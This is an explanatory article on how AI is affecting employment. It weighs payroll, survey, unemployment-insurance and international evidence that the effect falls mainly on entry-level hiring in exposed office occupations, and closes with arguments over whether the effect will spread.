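The decline among young workers has barely affected total employment. In the payroll sample used in the Stanford study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, employment grew by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab puts employment growth for workers of all ages since ChatGPT's release at 1.1% a year in the most exposed occupations and 2.0% in the least exposed.

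### Why young workers barely move the total

Workers aged 22 to 25 made up 7.4% of the Lab's sample in November 2022, and about 57% of them were in exposed occupations, so young workers in exposed jobs were about 4.2% of the sample. Employment in this group fell by 11%, which reduced total employment by less than half a percent. If it had grown by 10% instead, as it did for young people in other jobs, total employment would have grown by nearly 7% rather than 6%.

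A stable total is therefore weak evidence about beginners, because the total would look much the same whether AI had caused all of the shortfall or none of it. It is better evidence that AI has not displaced experienced professionals in large numbers. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed quintiles grew by about 10%.

Other researchers who look at totals have found little sign of displacement either. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab cites the Budget Lab at Yale, which found little relationship between AI exposure and employment in the government's monthly household survey, and Johnston and Makridis, who found that employment rose in the more exposed American sectors through 2024.

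The 6% overstates national growth because the Stanford sample includes only firms that lasted the whole period, and such firms tend to grow faster than average. Crane and Soto put growth across all private employers at 0.83% a year since ChatGPT's release, which would add up to about 3% over the same period.

### The latest official figures

American employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, after adding an average of 67,000 a month over the previous year, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). Economists had expected a gain of 90,000, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026), and revisions removed 78,000 jobs from the September and October totals.

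Unemployment was nonetheless low, at 4.0%, down from 4.5% a year earlier. Among people aged 25 and over with at least a bachelor's degree, it fell from 2.9% to 2.4%. If AI were putting large numbers of experienced professionals out of work, that rate should have risen.

The fall in unemployment makes the labor market look healthier than it is. Over the year, unemployment fell by about 913,000 people, but employment also fell, by about 123,000. The share of adults who have a job or are looking for one dropped from 62.5% to 61.8%. If that share had stayed at 62.5% and the extra people in the labor force had all been looking for work, the unemployment rate would be about 5.1%. That is an upper limit, since many of the people who left the labor force have probably retired or gone back to school.

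The rate for people with degrees also leaves out most new graduates, because it only counts people aged 25 and over. SIEPR puts unemployment among recent graduates at 5.6% in early 2026, 1.6 percentage points higher than three years earlier.

Among the major industries, finance comes closest to what we would expect if AI were reducing office employment generally. It has lost 129,000 jobs since its peak in May 2025. But high interest rates can also reduce lending jobs, and employment changed little in November in information and professional services, which also rely heavily on occupations exposed to AI.

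### Payroll records and the national survey

The American Community Survey, unlike the official totals, separates young workers by their exposure to AI. Through 2024, it shows a much smaller gap in employment growth between the most and least exposed than the payroll records do. The table gives that gap in percentage points from 2022 to 2024, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculated it.

| | ADP payroll sample | American Community Survey |
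|---|---|---|
| All industries | −13.2 | −2.2 |
| Professional, information and financial services | −23.1 | −21.3 |
| Education, health and public administration | −7.4 | +24.5 |

The difference in the first row falls outside the survey's margin of error, which runs from −5.5 to +1.1, so chance cannot explain it. The researchers considered three other explanations.

One is the make-up of the sample, which has too many manufacturers and wholesalers and too few shops and restaurants, besides its tilt toward large firms and exposed occupations. The Stanford sample also leaves out part-time workers, but this matters little, because the survey's gap was still only 1.9 points when the researchers limited it to full-time employees.

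In education, health and public administration, the survey shows employment growing much faster among the most exposed young workers than among the least exposed. Hospitals, schools and government offices employ many administrators and clerks, and some young people who could not find office jobs in banks or software firms may have found them there. In that case, the payroll records would be accurate for the industries where young people lost ground but not for the economy as a whole.

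The Census Bureau's reweighting of the 2024 survey accounts for some of the difference. Each respondent stands for many people. If 1,000 young clerks answer in both years, but each stands for 100 people in the first year and 105 in the second, the survey shows 5% growth. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues counted respondents without weights, the survey's gap grew from 2.2 to 4.7 points. That increase is less than a quarter of the original difference between the survey and payroll figures.

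The third possibility is that young people's jobs have moved to smaller firms that ADP's records mostly miss. Americans have been starting businesses at a much higher rate than before the pandemic. If large firms stopped hiring young analysts and small firms hired them instead, the gap would be large in ADP's records but small in national data.

The second row of the table is a good reason to doubt that young professionals moved to small firms in large numbers. The survey covers employers of every size, so after such a move it should show a much smaller gap than the ADP data in professional, information and financial services. The two gaps are almost the same, although the survey's margin of error there is wide, from about 7 to 35 points. The ADP result also barely changes when the researchers let firms enter and leave the sample.

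Young people in office jobs exposed to AI have probably lost ground in the industries where most people would expect AI to matter, but the loss across the whole economy is probably much smaller than the headline payroll figure. For 2022 to 2024, the gap in the survey was between a sixth and about a third of the gap in ADP's payroll data, depending on the weights. The payroll gap has since widened to about 20 points. If the ratio has stayed the same, the national gap would now be between 3 and 7 points, but the ratio may have changed.

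### People who never start work

The government's monthly household survey follows the same people for several months, so researchers can see whether they lose jobs or fail to find them. In *Young workers’ employment drops in occupations with high AI exposure*, Atkinson and Yamco of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas used the survey to trace the decline. They split occupations into thirds by AI exposure and looked at people aged 20 to 24. Between November 2022 and September 2025, the employment share of the most exposed third fell from 16.4% to 15.5%.

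Young people in these occupations did not become unemployed more often than before, and those who were already unemployed found work about as easily as other groups did. But fewer young people went straight into these jobs from outside the labor force, for example from college. Among young people entering the labor force, the share who found work in the most exposed occupations within a month has dropped by more than 3 percentage points since November 2023, while the share for the least exposed occupations held steady. Atkinson and Yamco found no similar pattern in earlier business cycles.

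This is useful support for the payroll finding that firms are hiring fewer beginners, because it comes from a separate source that also covers small employers. But the survey has few respondents in each group, so the researchers had to average over twelve months. They also warn that education or something else related to exposure could explain the result.

They also estimated how much the decline could have raised national unemployment. People aged 20 to 24 are about 9% of the labor force, and 9% of 0.9 points is about 0.08 points. So even if everyone missing from these jobs had become unemployed, the national rate would be only about 0.1 points higher.

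### Unemployment claims in California

California's unemployment insurance records cover people who lose jobs they already had. Claimants choose their last occupation from a list, so Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking AI-Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California*, could sort claims by how exposed each occupation is to AI. They found no statewide surge in claims from exposed occupations through May 2026. Highly exposed occupations accounted for 30.3% of claims in 2023 to 2025, up from 27.8% in 2017 to 2019, but the increase is not statistically significant.

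Some groups did worse. Among people with bachelor's degrees in highly exposed occupations, monthly claims rose from about 13,000 in November 2022 to more than 22,000 in July 2023, and were still about 16,000 in May 2026. In the San Francisco Bay Area, claims from highly exposed occupations rose by more than half after ChatGPT's release and stayed higher than in the rest of the state.

The 2023 peak came during the technology slump, before most employers were using language models for much work. In the Bay Area, claims also began to shift toward exposed occupations several months before ChatGPT came out. Hyman and colleagues therefore attribute the first rise mainly to the end of the pandemic boom. They find it harder to explain the continued high claims in 2025 and 2026 this way.

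To test whether layoffs caused by AI would show up in the records, the researchers chose six large employers that had announced "AI-driven" cuts. Before the layoffs, the six together produced about 100 claims a week. Claims jumped in the week of the layoffs, mostly from people in highly exposed jobs, and about 58% of those affected filed within ten weeks. The test confirms that mass layoffs show up quickly in the records, but it can't confirm that AI caused them, because the researchers relied partly on the employers' explanations.

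The records are much less informative about beginners, many of whom cannot claim unemployment benefits. California EDD's *AI and the Labor Market*, the state's page for the monthly tracker, leaves people aged 16 to 25 off its chart because their numbers are too small and erratic. The absence of a statewide rise in claims is good evidence against widespread layoffs but almost no evidence about entry-level hiring.

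### Workers' own accounts

Few workers say they have lost a job to AI. *ChatGPT said you'd lose your jobs right now* (Dixon, 2026) describes a YouGov survey of 1,250 employed Americans, conducted between July 30 and August 4, 2026. About 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023. About 6% had found a job that did not exist before AI, and about 9% had won a promotion or advancement they believed was related to it.

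The 3% is about 38 people, so a small number of wrong answers could easily distort it. If 2% of respondents had wrongly reported losing a job to AI, by ticking the wrong box or guessing, two-thirds of the reported job losses would be errors. The figure could also be too low, because the survey included only people with jobs and so missed anyone who had lost one to AI and was still looking for another.

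A smaller survey, Verasight's *Few people pin job losses directly on AI*, covers some of those missing people. In August 2025, 73% of Americans who had lost a job in the past year said AI had nothing to do with it, 9% said AI had reduced the need for their role, and 4% said AI had replaced them. Only 139 people answered, so the 4% is five or six people.

In Axios' *Youth poll* (2026), 27% of Americans aged 18 to 34 said that they or someone they knew had lost a job because an employer replaced them with AI. This is much higher than Dixon's 3%, but the two figures can be consistent because the poll question also covers everyone a respondent knows. If 3% of workers have lost a job to AI, the chance that a respondent or at least one of nine other workers they know has lost one is 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or 26%.

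Workers often cannot tell why they lost a job, and rejected applicants know even less about why they were not hired. These surveys put an upper limit on the number of people AI has visibly displaced so far, but they would therefore miss most of any effect on hiring.

### Other countries

If AI is reducing entry-level hiring, the decline should appear in other rich countries, where the same tools became available at the same time but interest rates, tax rules and labor laws differ. Researchers have mostly looked for this decline by ranking firms or occupations according to their exposure to AI. Ranking by exposure avoids the problem that firms choose whether to adopt AI, but anything else that hurt office work will still look like an effect of AI.

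#### Britain

King's College London's *New study reveals early impact of AI on job market in UK* (2025) reports that British firms whose staff were highly exposed to AI cut employment by 4.5% on average and junior positions by 5.8%. The study, by Bouke Klein Teeselink, used millions of job postings and LinkedIn profiles from 2021 to 2025. Highly exposed firms also became 16.3 percentage points less likely to advertise new jobs. In highly exposed occupations, job postings fell by 23.4% and advertised salaries by 6.3%. Postings fell most for software engineers and data analysts, and rose slightly for sales representatives.

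Employment fell by 9.6% at high-paying firms and hardly changed at low-paying ones. This is some evidence that AI is hurting well-paid professions, but many high-paying British firms are probably in technology and finance, which also hired heavily in the pandemic.

The timing is a problem here too. British Progress' *How the WFH factor complicates the AI jobs story* dates the 4.5% fall to 18 months after ChatGPT's release, in mid-2024. Few firms had reorganized their work around AI by then.

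#### The European Union

Entry-level employment at large firms fell by 8.1% in the European Union and 8.6% in the United States between October 2022 and October 2025. Bagnoli, Bouquet and colleagues (2026), in *Across the Atlantic*, calculated these figures from Revelio Labs' résumé data on about 2,150 companies in Europe and 3,900 in America. Employment of junior staff, one level up, fell by 6.4% and 7.2%. Employment of associates, the level above that, grew by 17.2% in Europe and 10.3% in America.

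Bagnoli and colleagues then compared more and less exposed occupations within the same firm in the same month, as the Stanford team did in its firm-adjusted estimates. This table gives the percentage difference in employment between the most and least exposed quintiles by October 2025.

| Job level | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Entry level | −3.2 | −3.1 |
| Junior | −4.0 | −5.3 |

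All four gaps are statistically significant. They are close to the Stanford team's latest firm-adjusted estimate of about 5% and far smaller than the simple payroll gap. The similarity between the regions is good evidence against causes specific to the United States, such as the 2022 tax rule on software development, but it does not rule out causes they shared, such as higher interest rates and remote work.

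The choice of exposure score weakens the result. Bagnoli and colleagues tried three scores on the 30 American companies in the Dow Jones index. They chose one based on the tone of news coverage about AI and particular tasks, partly because it showed larger declines in junior jobs at each higher level of exposure. By October 2025, junior employment had fallen 10.5 points further in the most exposed quintile than in the least exposed one on that score, compared with 3.9 points on the standard 2023 scores. Choosing a score because it fits the declines may overstate how well exposure explains them.

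Because Revelio's seniority grades depend partly on job titles, higher titles for new recruits could also explain part of the shift.

European government records show less of an effect. Bagnoli and colleagues cite a Finnish study of the whole population that found no clear difference in jobs or wages between occupations more and less exposed to AI in the first two years after ChatGPT. A Danish study found that early-career employment fell, but no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at others. Both studies stop by the end of 2024, so they don't cover the period when the American payroll gap widened further.

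#### Poorer countries

The International Labour Organization and the World Bank studied how much AI could affect jobs in 135 countries, which have about two-thirds of the world's workers. According to eTrade for all, an international partnership on digital trade, they found that exposure to AI is higher in rich countries, especially in clerical and professional jobs. In poorer countries, workers in jobs that AI could automate are often already online, but many others lack the connections and equipment to benefit from it, so disruption may arrive before productivity gains. The study does not estimate how many jobs AI has changed.

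### The case that the effect will spread

Total employment would fall much further if employment of older workers in exposed occupations began to decline as it has for young ones. The two most exposed quintiles account for about 66% of all employees in the payroll sample. An 11% fall among young workers in these quintiles reduced total employment by about 0.5%. The same fall among workers of all ages in these quintiles would reduce it by about 7%.

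Women would bear more of such a loss than men. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that women work in more exposed occupations than men at every age, in the payroll sample and in both national surveys.

Dario Amodei has forecast that half of entry-level white-collar jobs could disappear within five years, which would mean a fall of about 13% a year (0.87⁵ is about 0.5). In the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's data, young people's employment in the most exposed occupations has shrunk by 3.8% a year, less than a third as fast.

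The best argument that it could speed up is how quickly AI is improving at whole pieces of work. The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tests AI agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid people to do, and measures how often the result is at least as good as the professional's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects in October 2025, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded on 41.3% in November 2026.

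A rise like this can change what employers do suddenly. Suppose a client has 100 projects that would each cost $1,000 from a freelancer, checking an AI's attempt costs $100, and the AI itself is free. The client tries AI on every project and hires freelancers for the ones it fails. At a success rate of 2.5%, the client spends $10,000 on checking to save $2,500 in freelancer fees. At 41.3%, the same checking saves $41,300. AI becomes worth using once it succeeds more than 10% of the time, and demand for freelancers may barely change until then.

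But freelance projects are easier to hand to AI than most jobs, because the client has already decided what to ask for, written it down and separated it from other work. In Garicano's terms, the bundle is weak. Employees also do work that nobody has described in advance, so the index is a better guide to freelancing and outsourcing than to whether a bank will need fewer analysts.

### The case that institutions will slow it

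In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly but argue that people and organizations will set the pace of its effects. An employer can start using a better model in a day, but may need years to change who approves the work, who answers for mistakes and how the firm trains people. Kapoor and colleagues also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily verified results and on open-ended ones.

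The employment data so far fit this view fairly well. By one measure that Hyman and colleagues cite, the share of American businesses using AI rose from under 10% in 2022 to over 50% by February 2026, but employment in exposed occupations has kept growing. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab tracks 12 national indicators of an economic takeoff driven by AI. In May 2026, seven showed no evidence of a takeoff, three showed mild evidence and two showed strong evidence. Productivity growth, which should jump if AI were doing a large share of the country's work, had not changed. One of the two strong signals was the share of national income that goes to owners of capital instead of workers, but that share was rising long before ChatGPT.

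The payroll data end in June 2026, five months before an AI agent first passed 40% on the Remote Labor Index, so they cannot show how employers will respond to agents that good.

Institutions that are slow to change may also protect experienced workers better than beginners. Firms can stop recruiting without reorganizing, and much of a beginner's work is easy to verify, which is the kind of work Kapoor and colleagues think AI does best. If they are right, a sudden loss of jobs across the economy is less likely, but entry-level hiring could still keep falling.

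The gap will reach workers in their late twenties simply because today's younger workers will get older. A decline among people over 35 would be much better evidence that the pattern is spreading, since nearly all of them started their careers before ChatGPT. The payroll records show no clear sign of such a decline so far.
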